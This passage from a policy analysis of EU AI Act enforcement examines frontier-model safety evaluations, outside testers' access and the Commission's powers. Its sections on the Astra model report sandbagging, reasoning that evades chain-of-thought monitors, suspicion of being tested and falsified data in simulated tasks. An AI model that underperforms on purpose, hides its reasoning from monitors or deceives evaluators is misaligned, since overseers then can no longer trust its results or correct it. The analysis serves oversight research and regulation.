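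**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** are harder to evaluate. Evaluators can check whether a model answers expert questions correctly, and they can run human uplift studies. But nobody can run the complete test, because that would mean producing a weapon, so evaluators have to use harmless substitutes and argue that these are similar enough to the real thing. They broadly agree on the kinds of evidence they want, but their results are hard to compare, as GovAI complained.

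**Loss of control** involves both abilities and tendencies. Tests such as RepliBench can measure some of the abilities, including self-replication, much as cyber tests measure hacking. Tendencies are harder to measure. Testers want to know whether a model would resist correction or deceive its overseers in a situation it believed to be real, so a model's ability to recognize tests undermines these results the most. There is also no accepted way to estimate risk from, say, a moderate ability to replicate combined with a rare tendency to deceive.

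**Harmful manipulation** has perhaps the least settled evaluation methods. A test can show whether a model agrees to write propaganda, or whether one person changes their mind after talking to it. But the Code covers effects on large populations and important decision-makers, which depend on who sees the material, how often, and what else they read. Altering a test item can also change what it tests. Emmerson and colleagues had one person check a small sample of 24 pairs of original and altered items for each risk. The altered item still tested the same harm in 67% of the pairs on manipulation, compared with 79% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 92% for cyber and 96% for loss of control. Automated graders also agreed less closely with people on manipulation than on the other three risks.

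The high figure for loss of control shows that a question about shutting down a model can hold up when reworded. It does not show that the tests are mature, and it does not establish whether the answer indicates what the model would do with real access to its own controls.

"State of the art" thus sets a different practical standard for each risk. For hacking, the AI Office can point to specific, better tests that a provider failed to use. For manipulation, it may find no standardised test that measures something close to the harm. It would then have to focus on basic requirements such as sample size, records and a clear link to the scenario.

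### Is an imperfect test good enough?

A provider could accept every criticism above and still argue that it had complied. "State of the art" refers to the current forefront of research, so the duty is to use the best available method. A provider that properly uses the best existing test of manipulation has met the evaluation duty, even if that test is poor. Otherwise, no provider could comply until the science of evaluation was complete.

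Similarly, Mougan and colleagues accept partial tests as long as a test is realistic and specific enough for a concrete scenario, and nothing suggests that it is insensitive or unsound. The three cyber evaluations they compare leave out whole types of attack, such as breaking encryption.

Imperfect tests have also detected large changes. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites AISI's finding that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years, across more than 30 models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every field the institute tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Better tests might have given different figures, but they are very unlikely to have shown a different trend. A provider also does not need a precise estimate of risk to know that its safeguards need attention when a new version of the same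 model completes a network attack that no earlier model could complete.

Several known errors, including low token budgets, missing files and deliberate underperformance, make models look weaker than they are. A high score despite these errors is therefore hard to dismiss as evidence of ability, even if the harm that would follow remains uncertain.

The argument is convincing for tests that indicate a danger, but less so for tests that a provider uses to show its model is safe, because the same errors then work in the provider's favour. Even a long run of failed attempts is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If Halden's model had never reached the patient database in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still extend to about 7%. At that rate, criminals who used the model to attack 20 similar, equally undefended hospitals would have about a 77% chance of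 getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

A provider that uses the best available test is therefore protected from the charge that it evaluated badly, but it can still be faulted for concluding more than the test supports. If the best test cannot distinguish an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, point (b) still requires the provider to deal with the risk. The provider can set a wider safety margin, add safeguards that work even if the test was wrong, or release the model to fewer users at first. For manipulation and loss of control, the case for release may have to rest more on such precautions than on test scores.

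## Do providers' evaluations meet the Code?

Nobody outside the AI Office can fully answer this question, because the main evidence is in the Model Reports. Signatories send these to the AI Office but do not have to publish them in full. METR's template, which follows the Code on this point, commits a developer to publishing summaries only "as necessary".

Outsiders must rely on what companies choose to publish, mainly system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* calls Model Reports "basically system cards" that companies must give to the AI Office. But a Model Report must contain more than a typical system card, so a gap in the card does not prove a breach. Judging by what is public, the three leading American developers do much of what the Code describes, although they often give outside testers too little time. Some other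 signatories publish almost nothing about tests for dangerous abilities.

### What eight companies disclosed in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight companies' practices with two parts of the Code's Appendix 3, using the companies' documents and survey answers.

The institute first compared how the companies had elicited their models' capabilities. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported anything, and the institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools, rewritten prompts after studying failed attempts, and tested for weapons risks using versions without refusal training. Google DeepMind had allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at hacking tasks. OpenAI had allowed GPT-5 up to 12. It also said it used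 extra training and other techniques where relevant, but did not specify in which tests, so readers of its system card could not tell which low scores came from a fully elicited model.

In its second comparison, on external testing, the Future of Life Institute found information about five companies:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Publication by testers |
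|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and AISI | Two to three weeks | Company approval needed for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Google staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
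| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not given | No approval needed after release |

OpenAI's longest testing period was shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days, and Google DeepMind's may have been too. xAI did best on this measure, but its figure comes from a survey answer about testers it did not name. xAI had also disclosed nothing about elicitation.

Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, but its staff then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. If the AI Office received only those reports, it would see the provider's interpretation of an outside evaluation, so it would also need the testers' own analyses.

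These comparisons cannot show that any provider broke the rules in 2025. Several of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, are old enough that their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the practices were not new. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with companies' documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. It expressly did not assess legal compliance. CSET nevertheless judges that the final chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both findings can be true because a company may have precedents for only some of the measures, and its policy documents can mention a practice without showing how thoroughly the company carries it out.

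### Do signatories do better than non-signatories?

The broadest update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven independent experts graded it. The experts saw the relevant parts of the Code as background but did not grade compliance with it.

For risk assessment, which covers internal and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. All three have signed the Code. But xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, received a D-, and Mistral, which signed the whole Code, received an F. The three Chinese companies in the index also received Fs. Meta, which refused to sign, received a D+.

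The documents behind these grades differ greatly. Meta devoted 19 pages of its Muse Spark report to chemical and biological risks, and concluded that the model would be high-risk without safeguards. xAI covered its tests of Grok 4.1 for dangerous abilities in about two pages and did not assign the model a risk tier. The institute found no published tests of Mistral Large 3's biological or hacking abilities.

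Of these companies, the AI Office would have most reason to ask about Mistral, though there may be a good explanation. The index does not establish whether Mistral Large 3 is a systemic-risk model, and Mistral could have sent the AI Office evaluations that it never published. Both points also apply to xAI, but it signed only the chapter on systemic risk, so systemic risk was almost certainly its reason for signing.

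*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the documentation of 18 models from the Code's signatories with that of 21 models from other developers. The signatories were more transparent overall, but almost entirely because they explained better how customers may use their models. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards from across the industry. More than 90% covered technical categories, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

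Neither study examined how well companies run evaluations. *MÖVE*'s non-signatories also included many research labs that release their models openly, so the two groups differed in other ways besides signing the Code. The better grades of the three leading signatories are weak evidence that the Code improved anything, because all three were already publishing safety tests before it existed. That may be why they found it easy to sign.

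### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more detailed evidence. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The card is unusually informative, and two of the decisions it reports show how much a provider has to settle for itself even when it tests extensively.

The first decision arose in biology. OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did. But OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal leaves open whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI therefore reported two scores, one of them with refusals counted as successes:

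| Test | Threshold | Score without adjustment | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment moved only the tacit knowledge test across its threshold. That test has 60 questions, so the rise in its score from 63.3% to 90% amounts to 16 questions that Astra declined to answer or answered only in part. This put three of the four tests above their thresholds instead of two, and OpenAI treated Astra as High.

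The choice is defensible because it errs on the side of caution. If OpenAI had counted refusals as failures, better refusal training would have made Astra look less knowledgeable, even though someone who got past the refusals could still have used its knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from its calculations. Under that rule, Astra would still have exceeded the threshold on the tacit knowledge test, with 38 correct answers out of 44 (86%).

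The AI Office could still ask why OpenAI had to estimate. OpenAI had a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained not to refuse, which it gave to SecureBio and used in its own tests of more advanced biological abilities. Running the four laboratory tests on that version would have shown directly how many of the 16 questions the model could answer. The AI Office could also ask how accurately OpenAI's tools identify refusals, and how many of the four tests must exceed their thresholds before OpenAI treats a model as High.

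The rule also makes models harder to compare. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in score to that rather than to greater ability. This could matter under the Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose a provider's reference model had an adjusted score of 90% but knew only 70% of the answers. A later model that knew 85% and refused less often would appear no more capable. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used its scores in this way, but the AI Office should ask for unadjusted scores, or helpful-only results, whenever a provider relies on the exception.

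### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

The second decision concerned Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI uses other AI models to read this reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning gave these monitors less useful information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it was shorter and more often left out the incriminating part.

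Astra could also control its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI asked the models to follow odd rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. In a related test, AISI found that without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

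The result most relevant to the Code comes from OpenAI's test of sandbagging, in which it told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably tell if Astra was covertly trying to underperform.

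OpenAI had reasons for releasing Astra anyway. It had found evasion mostly when it told the model to evade. Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in most of the sabotage tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that a model's good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring is a second one. It also extended its monitoring to most outside use of Astra.

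The evidence of good behaviour is weaker because it partly depends on the monitoring that got worse. OpenAI's production monitor checks a model's reasoning along with its actions, so a model whose reasoning reveals less may receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's output showed such suspicion, the gap in serious flags remained. That check helps, but it cannot detect suspicion that a model does not write down.

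Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, drew more cautious conclusions than OpenAI. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's output often included suspicions that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

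The AI Office could ask a provider what result would have stopped the release, since better measurement could not settle how much monitoring the provider may give up. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model behaves well, but the card does not give the limit. The Model Report should state the limit, or say that there is none, among the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold.

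The AI Office could also ask how the finding affected OpenAI's other conclusions. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for the most dangerous level of biological ability, but those scores are reassuring only if it wasn't sandbagging. On an older test of protein binding, which OpenAI is retiring because of flaws, Astra scored 0%, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The drop may have another cause, and OpenAI reports no sign of sandbagging. But a signatory that must minimise the risk of sandbagging and cannot reliably detect it should at least explain such a drop and widen its safety margin.

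Harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, is also hard to find in the card. OpenAI's framework for severe risks has categories for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but none for manipulation. The AI Office would therefore have to look for that assessment in the Model Report.

### How Anthropic and Google made similar choices

Anthropic handled refusals differently when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 for biological risk, using several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets. It still could not say confidently whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway. This meets the purpose of the Code well because Anthropic did not treat an unclear result as a safe one.

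Anthropic relied more on personal judgment when it assessed whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, an ability that the Code links to loss of control. It tracked the pace of improvement across its models. It also relied on the view of its responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, who drew on conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not use them for the decision.

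This, too, is defensible, because Anthropic's engineers use the model every day and may know more about whether it can replace a senior researcher than any benchmark could show. But Appendix 3 expects evaluations to be reproducible, and another team cannot reproduce an executive's impression. The AI Office could ask for Anthropic's staff surveys and any record of disagreement.

Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests and described the changes in its documentation. The Code allows such changes if they do not materially affect the risk. Google again makes that judgment first, and the AI Office can use the description to check it.

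### How much access do outside testers get?

Appendix 3 leaves open much of what counts as adequate access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels and match each with a term from the Code:

- **Black-box access, with minimal information ("best practice"):** testers send the model prompts and read its answers. They may also see its chain of thought or use a helpful-only version.
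- **Grey-box access, with substantial information ("the state of the art"):** testers can also see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and train it further on their own data.
- **White-box access, with comprehensive information ("more innovative"):** testers can examine and alter the model's internal workings in full.

Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. When a model fails a test, a tester with black-box access has to guess whether a better prompt would have worked, while one who can train the model further can check whether the ability was there all along. The main drawback is the security risk, since internal signals can reveal how a company built its model. The paper suggests that testers work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises.

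By this scale, most of the access companies have described is black-box. In the 2025 comparison, the deepest access OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported was to a helpful-only or base version. A year later, SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra, and Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days with the model. Four private companies that tried to break Astra's safeguards could also see the stage at which a filter had blocked them, which Charnock and colleagues count as a grey-box feature.

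That does not automatically put the companies in breach. The three levels are the researchers' own reading of the Code. They accept that black-box access can be appropriate for a minor update or a low-risk model, but recommend grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. Astra would clearly count as such a jump, because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber risk. If the AI Office adopted this reading, OpenAI would have to show that its testers had enough access to reach reliable conclusions without the model's internal signals.

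Time is easier to judge because the Code gives a figure of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and named the short period as a reason to doubt its results. AISI said that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on Astra's monitorability, and it could not complete its tests of how the model behaves over long tasks. Having several organisations evaluate the same risk, which a provider could cite in its defence, doesn't make up for short evaluations if every team runs out of time before reaching the difficult part.

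### Mythos 5.1 and the UK testers

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. Comparable American organisations did get access. The model has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern in the British government.

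The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on companies to volunteer their models. The article also reports that AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and had just tested Astra, so Anthropic may have made a single exception rather than changed its policy.

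The Code lets providers choose their evaluators, so leaving out AISI is not in itself a breach. An American government body could qualify if it had the necessary expertise, access and time. Compliance depends on whether independent evaluators tested Mythos 5.1 for each systemic risk, which is unclear from the news reports. If the American testers looked only at hacking, for example, Anthropic would need other evaluators for manipulation and loss of control, or a valid exception.

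The limited release also makes it unclear whether the Act's duties apply, because they depend on a model being on the EU market. If none of the approved partners was in the EU, Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.1 was not on that market. However, the Commission treats later versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, so a version with a limited release may share its legal status with one that Anthropic sells in the EU. Anthropic has described the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as configurations of a single model, with Fable 5 for general use. If Mythos 5.1 has a similar counterpart on the EU market, the AI Office could ask for evaluations of the version with fewer safeguards, because the Code calls for testing with the fewest safeguards.

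### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic reported on the embedded evaluators it had promised soon after the release of Mythos 5.1. It had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

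OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could give evaluators much more access and time than most outside testers have had. An evaluator who stays for months can follow a model through development, read internal results and question the staff who produced them. That would address Apollo's complaint about Astra, provided the agreed scope included the relevant models and documents.

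They would not satisfy Appendix 3 on their own, because a signatory normally needs external evaluation for every systemic risk. For GPT-5, METR tested AI research, self-replication and sabotage, and Apollo tested deception, all of which bear mainly on loss of control. Anthropic would still need qualified evaluators for biological weapons, hacking and manipulation, and they are likely to be among those with less access. The AI Office would therefore learn more about compliance from the terms Anthropic gives its other evaluators than from those it gives METR.

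The limits on publication seem mostly compatible with the Code. For evaluations after release, OpenAI would need a special reason to request a delay beyond the Code's usual limit of 30 business days. Redactions are harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see what a company removed. Anthropic partly addressed this in its risk report on Mythos Preview by showing the text it had redacted to internal reviewers, promising it to some external ones, and asking them all to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

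It is still unclear whether embedded evaluators are independent, because they need the company's goodwill to stay. Even if they take no money, working inside a company for long periods could create the operational dependence that the Code rules out. The AI Office could ask who can end the arrangement, with how much notice, and whether an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding would still get access to the next model.

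## How can the AI Office check an evaluation?

A Model Report is the provider's own account of its tests. If the AI Office wants to check whether the account is complete or the tests were good enough, the Commission can request information or evaluate the model itself. It can also require the provider to act and impose a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence of increasing severity. Under the Act, only a few of the steps depend on an earlier one, but those conditions affect how the Office could build a case.

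### Requesting documents and information

Even without suspecting a breach, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's page *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

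The Office could ask Halden, the fictional provider, for the records of all 50 attempts on the practice network, the token budget, and any notes on why the team stopped improving the model's tools. A signatory has already promised to supply much of this, but if the Office formally requests it under Article 91, a misleading answer is clearly punishable. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It is unclear whether the second ground covers a report that a provider sends without a formal request.

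### When the Office may test the model itself

The European Commission's page *Article 92* gives two alternative grounds for an evaluation by the Office:

- **Compliance:** the Office wants to assess whether the provider has met its obligations, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Systemic risk:** the Office wants to investigate risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category.

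On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent. To use the compliance ground, it must already have gathered information from the provider and be able to explain what is still missing. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition. The Office can act on that ground without a formal alert from the scientific panel, because the Act's wording is "in particular following" an alert, although Christoph links the ground to one.

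The request for access must give reasons and a deadline. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes. The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means of access. It can also set minimum speeds and capacity, so a provider could not offer a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. Access may include:

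- an interface through which testers send the model prompts
- the source code and the model's weights, which are the parameter values that training produced
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

This is much deeper than the access most outside testers have described. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, which could otherwise let the provider see the test questions and train the model on them. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Office could justify taking a copy of the weights for a test that involves further training, but would struggle to justify it for repeating a multiple-choice test.

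### Who can test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can select them through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically disqualify an expert who has such a contract. This matters because organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most relevant experience, also have agreements with the companies they would be testing.

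A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high bar makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging each expert in turn. Experts must also protect confidential information and have adequate security, which could exclude small research groups that have the technical skill but no secure place to keep a frontier model.

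### The scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its 60 members serve two-year terms and nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The rules require members to be independent of AI providers but don't require them to be independent of the Code. These three know what the chapter was meant to achieve, but a provider that disputes the Code's interpretation of the Act might not regard them as neutral.

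The panel can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's page *Article 90*, it can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, to support an alert. The Office can ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

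Poor testing is not itself a ground for an alert. If panel members concluded from a system card that the provider had barely tried to elicit hacking ability, they would have to connect that weakness to a concrete risk before issuing an alert. With the support of a third of the panel, the member leading a task can ask the Office to have the Commission request the provider's records under Article 91. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

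The Office can also learn of problems from companies that build products on a model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These companies have to identify themselves, and few would know how a provider had tested its model. The provider's own staff are more likely to know, and eligible people can report anonymously through the Commission's separate whistleblower tool.

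### Requiring a provider to act

Under Article 93, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The text on the Commission's page *Article 93* sets no similar condition for withdrawal or recall, although proportionality would require strong reasons for either.

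Article 93 refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but the evaluation duty is in Article 55. Read literally, Article 93 therefore does not let the Commission order a provider to run a missing evaluation or repeat a poor one. The Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement describes the power more broadly, as making providers comply with "their obligations". A recital in Springlex's unofficial copy of the Act (2024) supports the broader reading, because it refers to enforcing "the obligations" through requests for measures. However, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot add to it, so a provider would have a reasonable argument for refusing such an order.

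The Commission could get much the same result by negotiation. If a provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A provider that faces a possible fine has a good reason to include better testing in its offer.

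The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can impose them only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. However, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, and Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to adopt only detailed arrangements, conditions and procedural safeguards. A provider could therefore argue that the regulation exceeds what the Act permits. The Commission's best answer would be that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

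### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is therefore the relevant limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. According to the European Commission's page *Article 101*, the same maximum applies to all four grounds:

- breaching the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
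- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation under Article 92

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for this. A provider can therefore be fined as much for hiding a bad evaluation as for the evaluation itself.

To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the amount. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which regulators use to charge a company for each day it refuses to cooperate. But the article's first paragraph only empowers the Commission to impose fines, so it is doubtful whether the Commission can charge by the day. If a provider withheld access, the Commission would probably have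 to bring a full case for a fine.

### The provider's defence and the time limits

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time. The March 2026 draft, summarised in CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), allowed a week less. The reply can be at most 50 pages, but test records and expert reports can go in annexes.

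After it receives the findings, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The provider gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Apart from exceptional cases, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full documents, and they may not share the contents with the provider. The provider cannot see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

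The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years start when it ends. A provider that sells an untested model is arguably in continuing breach until it tests or withdraws the model. A request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for example if the provider's information was misleading or the model's risks have changed significantly.

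### What if the provider ran no evaluation?

Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation specifies how the Commission would prove that an evaluation was inadequate. The answers for this case and the next two are therefore inferences from the text, and a court could disagree.

Suppose Halden has signed the Code and releases its model without any evaluation for harmful manipulation. Its Model Report should include all relevant results, so the Office could notice the omission simply by reading it. The Office would then use Article 91 to ask for every test plan and result on manipulation, with dates. It would have to prove four things:

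1. Halden's model was on the EU market, had systemic risk, and was past its compliance deadline.
2. Halden had not evaluated the model for manipulation.
3. No exception excused the omission.
4. Halden acted intentionally or negligently.

The AI Office could settle almost all of this from documents. If Halden replied that its staff had tested the model informally but kept no records, it would still have a problem, since Article 55 requires "documenting" adversarial testing as well as conducting it. If Halden instead cited the Code's exception for less advanced methods, it would have to produce the analysis that conclusively ruled out the risk. Negligence would be easy to show, because Halden had promised to evaluate the model for this risk.

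The Office would still have to show that the provider breached the Act, because the Commission cannot fine a company for breaching the Code. Article 55 of the Act does not mention manipulation, so the Office would have to argue that a provider cannot evaluate a model "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" while ignoring one of the main ones. A signatory could hardly disagree, since manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires it to assess.

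A non-signatory such as Meta has made no such promise, and could argue that its model poses no systemic risk of manipulation. The Office would then need evidence that the risk was plausible for that model, such as results from similar models or advice from the scientific panel. But a non-signatory must also show that it has complied by other adequate means, which it could not do without either an evaluation or a written reason for leaving the risk out.

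If the documents prove that Halden ran no evaluation, the Office would already have enough information about compliance, so it couldn't use the compliance ground to test the model. It would have to rely on the systemic-risk ground to find out how manipulative the model is.

### What if the elicitation was weak?

Now suppose that Halden did test its model for hacking but stopped after the first round, in which the model reached the patient database in 3 of 50 attempts. Halden never gave the model a file for notes or more computing time. The records show what Halden did, and the dispute is about whether it should have done more.

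The Office would have to show that Halden's method fell materially short of the state of the art when Halden ran the test. A technique published six months later would not prove that the test was inadequate. It could still matter, because signatories must update their Model Reports when materially better methods appear. To show negligence, the Office would also need evidence that Halden knew or should have known that a better method existed.

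The text does not require proof that better elicitation would have changed the result, since the duty concerns how the provider tests. But such proof would make the case much stronger. Records alone cannot show what a better tester would have found, so the Office could reasonably call them insufficient and use Article 92 to test the model itself. Suppose its experts succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts (32%), using only techniques that were widely known at the time. Halden had measured 6%, well below the 25% at which its own Framework required a filter and identity checks. The Office's result would show that poor testing had let Halden release the model without those safeguards.

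Halden could object that the experts had more time than was reasonable for a company of its size, tested a later version of the model, or tailored their tools to this particular network after reading Halden's records. The Office could prevent some of these objections by specifying the version in its access decision and fixing the experts' methods and budget in advance. The remaining disagreement would be between experts, and the Munich microscope judgment suggests that the Court would check whether the Commission had taken competent advice and given adequate reasons.

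The rules on access to the file could make this dispute harder to resolve. The best proof that a technique was available might be another company's confidential Model Report. Halden's outside experts could normally read the full report, but the engineers who designed the test could see only a redacted version, so they might be unable to explain why the other company's method would not have worked on their model.

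Halden is a signatory, so its testers must match the attackers in its scenario. The Office could therefore also use that scenario against it. If moderately skilled criminals would obviously have given the model somewhere to keep notes, Halden failed to meet a standard that it helped to set. The Office could reach that conclusion without deciding where the forefront of research lies.

A non-signatory could argue that "state of the art" in the Act means something less demanding than the Code's definition. The Office would then have to defend its interpretation before it could criticise the test. The provider would still have to show that its own method was adequate, and a refusal to explain why it stopped at 50 attempts would count against it. Guidance could help the Office whether or not the provider had signed the Code. The Code's chairs, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, ask the Office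 to keep explaining how to comply as methods develop. A provider that ignored published guidance on elicitation could not easily claim that it did not know what the Office expected.

### What if the evaluation followed the Code but settled little?

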